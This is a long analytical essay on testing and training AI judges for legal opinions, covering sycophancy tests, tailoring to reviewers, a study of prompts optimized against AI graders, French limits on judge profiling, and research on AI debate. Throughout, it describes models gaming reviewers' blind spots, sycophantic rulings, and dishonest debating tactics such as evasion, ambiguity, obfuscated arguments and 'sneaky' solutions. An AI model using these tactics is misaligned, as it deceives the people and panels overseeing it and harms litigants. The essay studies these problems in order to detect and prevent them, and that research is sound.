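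Testing both descriptions of the panel is essential because a model that rules purposively for a purposive panel might be a sycophant or might just be a purposivist. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with the reverse claim. The first result alone would look like flattery, but the second shows that the model had a stable preference for books.

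The instructions must describe what the reviewers think without telling the model what to do. If the court orders the model to "read statutes purposively," the model may properly change the result to comply. The statement "most of your reviewers read statutes purposively" only describes the audience, so it might reasonably affect how much the opinion explains but should not affect which party wins.

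In use, a model's input is more likely to contain reviewers' names than descriptions of them. If the file names the reviewing arbitrator, the model's training data may include that person's past decisions. The developer should therefore also run the test with the names of reviewers whose views are well known. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Removing reviewers' identities from the input is an easy precaution.

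The changed-views test will not help if the panel's views are already built into the model. A model trained for months on ratings from seven purposivists and three textualists may rule for the tenant whatever its instructions say about the reviewers. It would pass the test even though the tenant won because of the panel's makeup.

To detect that, the developer has to vary whose ratings go into training, so that the raters' views differ. If the developer recorded who gave each existing rating, one reward model can be trained on the purposivists' ratings and another on the textualists', and both can score the same pairs of opinions. Where the two models give the higher score to opinions with different winners, the mix of views on the panel may decide the case, and a lawyer should review it.

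The developer could also give the two groups equal weight. In the eviction case, the incorrect opinion would then get 0.60 and the correct one 0.70, so the landlord would win. Equal weighting works here because the two groups lean in opposite directions and the developer knows which group each judge is in. If nearly every judge on the panel leans toward sympathetic defendants, there is no opposing group to balance them.

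## Tailoring arguments to particular reviewers

A model can also raise its ratings without changing who wins. In the eviction case, the highest court's ruling on the deadline means the landlord should win. An opinion written for a textualist could open with the words of the statute, and one for a purposivist with the reasons a legislature might want eviction disputes to end quickly. Both would then cite the ruling and find for the landlord. Tailoring differs from sycophancy in that the model adapts the form, emphasis or choice of arguments to the reader, but not the conclusion.

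Volokh writes that what persuades depends on who is reading, so developers would have to program a brief-writer to adjust, just as lawyers teach their juniors to. The program might also account for rhetorical preferences that vary between places and even between people. Human judges write for particular readers too. Volokh cites Justice Elena Kagan, who described her move from Solicitor General to the Supreme Court as going from persuading nine justices to persuading eight. He also notes that trial judges in Pennsylvania often end their opinions by telling the appeals court that it should affirm.

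Training on a panel member's ratings rewards the AI judge for tailoring its opinions to her. Much of this tailoring is harmless. If she learns that the judge stated the result first because she likes it that way, she has no reason to complain. But she would have good reason to complain if the judge had put a doubtful calculation in a footnote because she never reads footnotes, and the training rewards that too.

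### What one reader's ratings reveal

Suppose half of the opinions a panel member reads begin with a summary, and she approves about half of all opinions. In Volokh's test she rates 110 of them. The standard error of the difference between her approval rates with and without a summary is

√(0.25/55 + 0.25/55) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percentage points. If she really approves opinions with summaries 10 points more often, the developer could not tell that from chance. After 1,000 ratings the standard error is about 3 points, and the preference would stand out.

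The same calculation works for other features. One member might prefer short opinions, another might trust anything that cites a leading treatise, and a third might dislike sarcasm about the losing side's lawyer. A developer will usually learn the tastes that all ten members share before individual ones, because a single test yields 1,100 ratings from the whole panel, though these are less informative than ratings of 1,100 different opinions.

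A member's ratings also reveal what she doesn't check. She might approve opinions with misquoted testimony 20 percentage points less often than other opinions, but approve opinions with wrong interest calculations at her usual rate. Training can exploit this even if nobody labels the calculations as wrong. Because misquotations lower its ratings, the trained model will misquote less, but it has no incentive to fix its arithmetic.

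The reward model can learn each member's preferences separately only if each rating is labeled with the member who gave it. Even then, all ten members read the same opinion, so the AI judge can't write a version for each of them, but it can write for a majority. If six votes are enough, the easiest strategy is to persuade the six most persuadable members and ignore the other four.

Knowledge of individual reviewers is more useful when one identified person reviews each draft, as an arbitrator does at the American Arbitration Association. The edits might show that one arbitrator always rewrites the introduction and never changes the damages table, though the association hasn't suggested in its publicity that it uses edits this way.

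### Swiss exam answers and two AI graders

The closest legal experiment used AI graders instead of lawyers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revised the instructions that language models receive before answering Swiss university law exam questions. The questions come from LEXam, a public collection in English and German that covers Swiss, European and international law. Two graders, the typically lenient Qwen3-32B and the typically strict DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers from 0 to 100.

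A model revised the instructions automatically. It answered 60 questions four times each, and the grader scored the answers. The model then looked at answers that had scored worse than those written under LEXam's original instructions, described what had gone wrong, and edited the instructions. The researchers tried the edited versions on 240 other questions and kept the best one. After six such rounds, they tested the final instructions on 2,541 new questions, using both the grader that had given the feedback and the one that had not.

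They did this with four models. The table shows how many points each gained over the original instructions.

| Model | Strict feedback, strict grader | Strict feedback, lenient grader | Lenient feedback, lenient grader | Lenient feedback, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +2.31 | +5.45 | +7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +1.00 | +4.20 | +3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.21 | +6.51 | +3.92 |
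| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +5.77 | +6.74 | +12.06 |

Gains ranged from 2.79 to 6.74 points when scored by the grader that gave the feedback. Instructions developed with lenient feedback transferred better to the other grader. For three of the four models, the strict grader even gave them higher scores than instructions developed with its own feedback.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to differences in the graders' complaints. The strict grader mostly objected to things the answers shouldn't have included, which led to narrow prohibitions and rules that fitted only the practice questions. The lenient grader mostly objected to omissions, which led to general outlines for legal analysis, with steps such as listing the questions, finding the legal basis for each, weighing arguments on both sides and concluding.

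Under strict feedback, the instructions also accumulated fictional legal terminology. Qwen3-32B was instructed to apply a framework of "Ist-Zustand, Zieldefinition, Normkonzept" (current state, goal definition, norm concept), which is not a method for solving legal cases, and to treat "statutory anomalies" as "unambiguous tax anchors" for general partnerships. Qwen3-235B's instructions gave Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code as an example of a defamation provision, although it covers false accusation. Both sets of instructions raised the scores from both graders. The nonsense may have contributed nothing to the gains, but optimizing for the graders' scores did not remove it.

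The researchers also optimized Qwen3-32B's instructions against an ensemble of graders, counting only the lowest score each answer received. The ensemble's score rose by 0.79 points. The new instructions raised the lenient grader's scores by 0.99 points and lowered the strict grader's by 0.78. These changes are not much larger than chance variation. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to conflicting feedback, since the graders penalized opposite kinds of error. A panel with opposing tastes may likewise be harder to exploit, but a developer would also find it harder to learn from.

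These numbers are grader scores, so they can't show whether the answers became more correct. Elganayni and colleagues read the ten answers whose scores rose most. They found the originals weak and the new ones more detailed, legally plausible and closer to the method that German-tradition law schools teach. In one case, the original instructions had kept the model from the right answer by limiting which law it could apply. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the ten answers with the largest gains are not a representative sample of all 2,541. All ten were also longer than the originals, and AI graders often score long answers higher.

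### How much personal information adds

Knowing about individual reviewers may make an AI judge only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing political conversations. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such information, and trained a reward model that used it to choose replies. The last two methods also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points of persuasion on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. With the open Llama models, a reward model without the personal data added 2.32 points, about five times as much.

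This is good evidence against the popular fear that AI will persuade people mainly by knowing who they are. If legal panels are similar, a developer would gain far more from learning what persuades lawyers in general than from studying ten of them individually.

The study is weaker evidence about reviewers who rate hundreds of opinions. A model can learn little about how a person reads an argument from nine demographic and political facts, but more from a thousand ratings that record what that person accepted and rejected. The participants also talked with the model for about nine minutes on average, so even a model without their data could find out what they cared about from their replies. A judge can't adjust an opinion while someone is reading it, so knowing the reader beforehand might help more. But an opinion has to suit all ten panel members at once, which leaves less room for personalization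 than a private conversation.

### Profiling judges

Advocates have long tried to learn what a particular judge likes by reading the judge's decisions and asking colleagues who have appeared before that judge. Judge analytics does this with software and large collections of rulings. *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) describes the aim as identifying a judge's personal predilections and preferences, and maybe even bias.

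France restricted the practice in March 2019. Under the wording of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, nobody may reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Violations carry up to five years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*.

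French judges were reportedly alarmed by public data suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum applications (Legal Futures, *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"*). Verfassungsblog (2019) traces the dispute over the ban on naming judges to SupraLegem, a legal analytics project whose developer received a flood of emails from lower-court judges. It also records the objection that the ban violates free speech, and quotes one critic who called the law a "complete shame" for French democracy. The public has an interest in knowing whether the outcome of an asylum case depends on who hears it, and the ban makes that harder to find out.

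The ban left judges' names in published decisions unless a judge could show that publication threatened someone's safety or privacy. In 2025, after people insulted and threatened named judges on social media, a working group chaired by Daniel Ludet recommended almost unanimously that courts remove all judges' names (*Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice*). A 2026 criminal justice bill included such a rule, which another Assemblée nationale amendment describes as a way to stop people profiling court staff with generative AI. The Assembly deleted the rule. A joint committee of both chambers kept it out in July 2026 because it lacked a majority there, according to Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*.

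A reward model that predicts how each panel member will react to an opinion is a form of judge profiling. The French ban probably doesn't cover a panel's ratings, because the members give them voluntarily and the ratings aren't identity data from court decisions. A developer who added the members' published rulings to the training data would come much closer to what the ban prohibits.

An adopter could limit individual tailoring by removing reviewers' names from the ratings before the developer receives them. But the developer needs to know who gave which rating to check whether purposivists and textualists favor different winners. An independent body could keep the names and tell the developer only which broad group each reviewer belongs to. This would work poorly on a panel of ten, where a group might have just one or two members.

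### Testing on a fresh panel

To find out how much of a model's improvement comes from tailoring, an adopter can show the model's opinions to experts whose ratings played no part in training. Both these experts and the training panel should also rate opinions from before training, because one panel may be stricter. In the Swiss experiment, gpt-oss-20b's instructions from strict feedback raised scores by 3.40 points with the strict grader but by only 2.31 with a new, lenient one. The final score was still higher with the lenient grader (54.22, against 49.67 with the strict one), because the lenient grader had also scored the original answers higher.

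Suppose the training panel approves 50 percent of a model's opinions before training and 75 percent afterward, while a fresh panel approves 45 percent and then 60 percent. Approval rises by 25 points on the training panel and 15 on the fresh one. The best estimate is that 10 points of the training panel's increase came from appealing to its particular habits, such as one member's trust in a certain treatise. The other 15 points could come from better legal reasoning or from exploiting weaknesses that both panels share, and the comparison can't separate the two.

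Ten fresh reviewers may be too few. If the gain varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference between two panels of ten is

12 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 5.4

so a 10-point drop could still be chance. With 30 reviewers on each panel it falls to about 3.1. Having the same ten people read more opinions would not help much with this problem, because the uncertainty is about which people the adopter happened to recruit. It is worse where expert raters agree little with one another, as they do in one of the debate experiments discussed later.

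The result also depends on how the fresh reviewers differ from the old ones. In the Swiss experiment, every gain from strict feedback shrank with the lenient grader, but two of the four gains from lenient feedback grew with the strict one. An adopter who tested only lenient feedback with a strict grader might have concluded that tailoring was not a problem. It would be better to recruit several kinds of reviewers, such as retired judges from another state, practicing lawyers and law professors, and to look at each group's results separately.

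Even the members of a varied panel may all read an opinion less critically when it says a rule is "well settled". Volokh grants in a footnote that retired judges may be open to emotional appeals that the legal culture accepts, and he counts those appeals as legitimate persuasion. Some surely are, but a model that learned to use them in place of sound reasoning would do just as well on a new panel from the same culture. AI graders can share weaknesses too, since the trained model that exploited Liu and colleagues' gold-standard grader also did very well with a different one.

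Seeded cases would help to reveal such shared weaknesses, by showing whether the fresh panel also accepts more wrong opinions after training than before.

### When reviewers recognize the author

Training can undermine the blinding in Volokh's test even if nobody reveals who wrote each opinion, because a model will tend to repeat a formula that succeeds. In the Swiss experiment, gpt-oss-120b's instructions from lenient feedback laid out a fixed order of sections, from overview and key questions to analysis and conclusion. If ten of the 110 opinions in a persuasion test followed that outline, panel members would soon notice that those ten had the same author, and anyone who had used a chatbot could probably guess that it was the AI.

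A member who distrusts AI might then rate those opinions lower, and one who expects computers to be accurate might rate them higher. Familiarity could do more damage than either bias, because a reader who has approved thirty sound opinions in the same style may check the next one less carefully. Her rating would then reflect the model's reputation more than the opinion itself. If the developer keeps training on such ratings, the reward model will learn to reward the style itself.

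Nearly all the opinions rated during training come from the model, so hiding their source would achieve little. Those raters will know the model's style well, and the final test should therefore use people who did not rate opinions during training.

The organizers can check whether the blinding worked by asking members, after they rate each opinion, whether they think a computer wrote it. The organizers should then compare how often members suspect the program's opinions with how often they suspect the judges'. If the figures are 60 and 15 percent, the members can often recognize the program's opinions. Overall accuracy is a bad measure, because a member who always answers "human" will be right on 100 of the 110 opinions.

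Recognition matters only if it affects the ratings. To measure that, the organizers could give a separate group of reviewers the same opinions, randomly labeled "written by a judge" or "written by AI", and tell them afterward that the labels were random. Any difference in approval between the labels would come from what reviewers believed about the author.

Giving all the opinions the same headings and a similar length would remove the most obvious clues to who wrote them. An editor could also remove many characteristic phrases by rewriting every opinion in a neutral style. But heavy editing might improve a badly organized human opinion or weaken a good one, and the panel would then be rating the editor's work along with the judge's.

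## How an opposing critic could restore the link to correctness

In court, a lawyer who leaves out an unfavorable case can expect the other side to bring it up. The persuasion test has no such opponent, but a developer could add one by training a second AI system to criticize the first one's opinions and having the panel rate each opinion only after reading the criticism.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of contest as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each copy gains exactly what the other loses.

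The copies learn by self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. As one gets better at arguing, the other has to get better at finding flaws. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask for an answer directly, since a model trained against a critic should give answers that hold up when challenged. An AI judge trained this way could issue ordinary opinions without a critic taking part in the case.

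The method works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because the opponent can easily win by refuting a false statement.

Debates can be short because each side can go straight to the point that would change the judge's mind. In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice suggests Alaska for a vacation and Bob suggests Bali. Alice says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of argument out of the many they could have pursued about the two places.

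### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program, which on its own can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater can give it evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. The persuasion test resembles this setup because one writer submits one opinion for checking. If an opponent can reply, and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the program can settle a wider class called PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

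The method lets the critic choose which part of the writer's work to check. Irving and colleagues use it to count prime numbers, but it would work just as well for damages. Suppose an opinion awards a builder the sum of 1,024 invoices and gets the sum wrong. The critic asks for the subtotals of the first and second 512. If these add up to the claimed total, at least one must be wrong, so the critic picks a wrong one and asks the writer to split it again. After ten splits, they disagree about a single invoice, which a panel member can read in a minute.

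The theorem shows that perfect debaters would give the right answer if the judge applied a suitable checking procedure without error. It doesn't show that human judges come close to such a procedure or that training produces anything like perfect play, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy. There is a further gap in law because no program defines what counts as "reasonable notice," even though one can compute the sum of the invoices.

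### From the most persuasive opinion to the best defended one

For an AI judge, the simplest version of debate has a writer and a critic. The writer drafts an opinion o, the critic attacks it with a criticism c, the writer answers with a reply a, and the panel rates the opinion after reading everything. Let P(o, c, a) be that rating. Volokh's rule picks the opinion with the highest P(o). The new rule is

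chosen opinion = the o with the highest value of min_c max_a P(o, c, a)

For each opinion, the critic chooses the criticism that leaves the rating lowest after the writer's best reply. The writer chooses the opinion for which this lowest rating is highest.

In the earlier example where tuning reversed a result, the best opinion for the correct side was rated 7.5 and the best one for the wrong side 8.0. Suppose the strongest attack on each lowers the correct opinion's rating by 0.5 points and the wrong one's by 3.0. The ratings become 7.0 and 5.0, and the system decides correctly again.

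For the correct opinion to win again, the critic has to lower the wrong opinion's rating by over half a point more than it lowers the correct one's. If its attacks take 1.0 point from the correct opinion and 1.2 from the wrong one, the ratings fall to 6.5 and 6.8, and the wrong opinion still wins. A critic can also cause mistakes. Before tuning, the correct opinion led by 7.0 to 6.0. If it followed an unpopular rule and lost 2.5 points under attack while the wrong one lost 1.0, the wrong opinion would win by 5.0 to 4.5.

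### One opinion under attack

The hypothetical opinion described earlier persuaded eight of ten panel members while relying on an overruled precedent. Suppose a shop tenant in that case stopped paying rent because the roof leaked. The opinion rules for the tenant, citing *Alder*, a 1994 decision that let tenants withhold rent until the landlord made serious repairs. It doesn't mention *Birch*, in which the state's highest court overruled *Alder* in 2011, or *Cole*, in which an appeals court ruled against another tenant with a leaking roof.

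The critic could raise both omissions, but the writer could then argue for pages about whether the leak in *Cole* was as bad. A well-trained critic therefore leaves *Cole* out and says only that *Birch* overruled *Alder*. The writer replies that *Birch* applies only to leases that require rent "without deduction," and that this lease has no such clause. The critic answers that the lease in *Birch* didn't have one either.

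The result now depends on one fact. A panel member opens *Birch*, finds the lease described on the second page, and sees that the critic is right. This takes perhaps five minutes, but checking every citation in the opinion could take hours. Seven of the eight members who approved the opinion change their minds, so its rating falls from eight to one.

Training on the new rating teaches the writer that an opinion based on *Alder* scores badly and that an opinion for the landlord discussing *Birch* scores well. It also rewards looking up the later history of every precedent, because the critic will do so. A citator could have flagged *Alder* without any debate, but it would have been less likely to expose the writer's excuse about the missing clause.

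The writer's reply protects sound opinions. Suppose the writer rules for the landlord under *Birch*, and the critic claims that a 2015 statute restored the right to withhold rent. The writer replies by quoting the statute's first section, which limits the statute to homes. Without that reply, a correct opinion might have lost several votes because of the false criticism.

### Disputes that end in a value judgment

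A critic would also help in the eviction case by quoting the highest court's ruling against extending the deadline. Only some panel members had remembered this ruling, and the landlord should win once the critic has quoted it.

Suppose the highest court had never ruled on the question. The critic says the opinion for the tenant ignores the statute's words, and the writer says the legislature never meant those words to apply to people in hospital. The panel can't look up who is right. It will probably split much as it would have without a debate, and the tenant will win because seven of the ten members favor purposive reading.

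Even when a dispute has a right answer, true criticisms may be no more persuasive than false ones. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, or identifying the questions that people judge badly. A majority vote won't help if most of the judges share the bias.

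Many legal standards also require a court to weigh several considerations at once, for example when deciding which parent should have custody of a child. A debate, however, follows one line of argument at a time. One debater can summarize how the evidence adds up and let the other attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether this works when the considerations combine in a more complicated way than simple addition.

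In the debate game, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. This rule suits law poorly because an opinion may give two independent reasons for its result, and appeals courts often uphold decisions despite errors that didn't affect the outcome. The instructions should therefore require the panel to consider whether a flaw changes the outcome.

A developer can at least check whether a debate has settled. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's view after each statement. If that view is still changing with every reply near the end, the debate hasn't converged, and the developer could send the case to a human judge.

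### What the critic has to know

The critic must be about as capable as the writer, or the writer may learn to make false claims that the critic can't refute. Self-play meets this condition by using the same model for both. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic also needs a usable advantage over the judge, and the judge must verify the critic's claims rather than trust them.

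Equal ability is not enough if the critic can't see the evidence. In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a related problem in which interested parties can withhold facts but can't forge them. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes their result as showing that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In a lawsuit, a fact that would change the winner normally helps one of the parties, so this condition often holds. It fails when both parties want to hide the same fact, such as a side agreement to understate the rent to the tax office. An AI critic rewarded for lowering the opinion's rating would have no reason to keep that agreement secret.

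Competition can also reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to publish test results for their own drug. If neither publishes, each sells to 25 percent of customers, and if both publish, each sells to 34 percent. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20 percent while its rival sells to 40, so neither publishes. If each could also publish results for the other's drug, the results for both drugs could become public.

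The critic should therefore have access to everything the writer has, including documents that the opinion doesn't cite. It could never find the tenant's missing email if it had only the opinion to read. Even with full access, it can't produce evidence that neither party filed. Courts face this problem whenever two witnesses disagree about an unrecorded phone call. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

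### A critic can also mislead

Like the writer, a critic trained on the panel's ratings is optimized to sway the panel. If an unfair criticism lowers the rating, training will reinforce it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they think rewarding both debaters for honesty would make things worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

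An easy tactic for the critic is to raise twelve objections when the writer has room to answer four. In the political conversations described earlier, the number of claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model excludes this problem by assuming that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. A developer could limit the critic to one objection at a time.

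*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports other tactics from experiments with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, steered the discussion away from their weak points, and made ambiguous statements whose meaning they decided later. To stop the evasion, Barnes and Christiano had each side state its claims and objections explicitly, then followed a single objection into the next round.

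To deal with ambiguity, they introduced a form of cross-examination. The organizers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and its opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate. Suppose the writer in the rent case first uses "serious disrepair" to include any leak, and later says it means only structural damage. The saved copy would probably give the first definition, and the critic could quote it.

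Some misleading arguments contain only true claims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments to serve another purpose. In their model, the debater slants its estimates too slightly to lose, but the information conveyed by these slants can add up over the rounds. In the rent case, the landlord might deserve to win both because of *Birch* and because the tenant never reported the leak. A critic can refute neither reason, but a writer that favored landlords in general would choose *Birch* because an opinion based on it would affect many more shop tenants.

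Training would also need far more verdicts than ten retired judges could give, so a reward model would have to judge most of the debates. The reward model could be a weak point, because according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), less capable AI judges don't gain from debate the way people do.

Wrong verdicts may also do more damage in debate than in ordinary training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) considers debaters who have to learn the right answers from the verdicts alone. It proves that on some problems, debaters who would make only d mistakes with a perfect judge make a number proportional to d × k if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, twenty wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labeled answers, mistakes grow roughly in step with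 the number of wrong labels. These are worst cases, and nobody knows whether legal questions resemble them. The paper also describes problems that opposing debaters never learn to solve but cooperating ones learn quickly, so a zero-sum contest is not always the best way to use a judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the invoice example, the critic always knew which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

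To build one, the debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true, and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then adds more claims in the same way. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 1,024. At least one is almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

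In a legal version, an opinion might hold a contractor responsible for finishing a building 90 days late, based on 200 findings about which tasks delayed which others. The critic has good reason to doubt the conclusion, because a similar project under another contractor was just as late, but it can't identify which finding is wrong. If two of the 200 are wrong and the panel checks five at random, it has about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one. It would have to check 137 to have a 90 percent chance.

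Even if all 200 findings are correct, a dishonest critic can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. The panel would see almost the same debate whether or not there is a mistake. One side would trust a long argument, the other would doubt it, and every finding that anyone checked would turn out to be true. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that they fail only if many steps are wrong.

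### Estimating the chance of a flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the critic an easier job. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability the estimator got wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover earns more for exposing a larger error. The two repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

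In the building case, an estimator who suspects two mistakes but can't locate them would give each finding a 99 percent chance of being true and call the conclusion probably false. The estimator can win this way without finding the mistakes. If the prover points to a finding that is certainly true, it gains almost nothing, because the estimate was off by only one percentage point.

The drawback is that an honest prover with 200 correct findings also loses, because the method can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both. It accepts only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. When 200 findings must all be true, ρ is 200, because a 0.5 percent chance of error in each would make the conclusion certain to fail if no two errors ever occurred together.

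Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in legal arguments, which combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That is plausible for many claims. A negligence claim, for example, requires a duty, a breach, causation and damage, so ρ is only 4 at that level. A small ρ is less plausible for long technical arguments like the one about the building.

They also assume that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim its argument depends on. If both assumptions hold often enough, the trained prover is right in more than 1 − 5ε of cases, or 95 percent for an ε of 1 percent. This condition is demanding, because with a ρ of 4 and two levels of smaller claims, each assumption could fail in only about 1 case in 6,400. The guarantee is also an average, so it gives an individual litigant little assurance. The theory is still changing, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error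 in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since found a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The critic may either challenge one of the smaller claims or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the argument loses. Their example, about research papers, also works for precedents. Suppose an opinion lists 66 of 99 decisions as supporting a rule, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be listed wrongly, and a critic who checks ten of them at random has a 96 percent chance of finding a mistake. If the opinion lists only 50 of the 99, a single mistake would reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

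Honesty is then the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. To improve much further, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

Both methods have trouble with close cases, which are common in court. If the evidence favors the tenant by 51 to 49, any honest argument for her is sensitive to small errors, and so is any argument for the landlord. Unlike a scientist, a court can't leave such a question open, and it usually rules against whoever has the burden of proof.

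### Training opinions to be checkable

A developer can also use an adversary to make correct opinions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on grade-school math problems. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier model would accept and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and they kept retraining the verifier to tell the two apart. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky model's.

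For an AI judge, this would require cases with known answers, such as the seeded cases described earlier. The sneaky model would also provide convincing wrong opinions to measure the panel's false positive rate. The developer would have to guard the model carefully, since it is designed to write wrong opinions that people accept.

### If every side can argue brilliantly

In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024), the law professor Richard Re considers what would happen to courts if anyone could produce excellent legal arguments cheaply. In his hopeful scenario, AI systems make the best possible case for each side, and it becomes clear either which side is right or that the law gives no answer. He imagines a rule under which a neutrally tested AI tool writes a dissent from every judicial opinion, ideally before the court decides. The tool would act as the opposing critic, and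 it would add most when a judge decides alone.

Re notes that this scenario assumes the best arguments reveal the true state of the law. They might instead leave different readers equally confident of opposite answers, especially if AI systems write for conservative or liberal audiences.

He thinks a third outcome, in which persuasive reasoning becomes easy to produce whether or not it is correct, is at least as likely as the first. Even an easy case then attracts a sophisticated argument for the losing side, and readers stop relying on opinions and go by who wrote them or which result they reached. A panel that has read fifty brilliant exchanges about "reasonable notice" might do the same and approve whichever result it liked at the start. Its ratings would then mostly reflect its members' existing views, and a model trained on them would learn sycophancy despite the critic.

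The hopeful scenario seems most likely for disputes like the one over *Birch*, where someone can check the disputed point by reading a page. For other disputes, an adopter could test whether the panel is responding to the arguments or to their order. Half the members would finish with a closing statement from the critic, and half with one from the writer. If 70 percent approve an opinion when the writer speaks last and 45 percent when the critic does, the rating depends heavily on who speaks last.

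## What experiments on debate show

Most tests of debate have used short stories, mathematics, computer programs or scientific claims. The last experiment in this section uses real appeals, but with AI models as judges.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one advocate argues for an answer unopposed. The persuasion test resembles consultancy because each panel member reads one opinion and no reply to it. But experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas an AI judge would presumably be right more than half the time.

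### Hidden stories and checked quotations

The first clear success came from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be exact quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine.

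Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, the consultant caused 52 percent of the errors by hiding the relevant evidence behind other material. Michael and colleagues therefore expected more skilled advocates to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

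A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a large benefit from debate with AI debaters. The experiments used the same collection of stories, again hidden from the judge, and three rounds of argument. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

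| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story got 92.5 percent right. Debate therefore closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between that judge and one given no information about the story.

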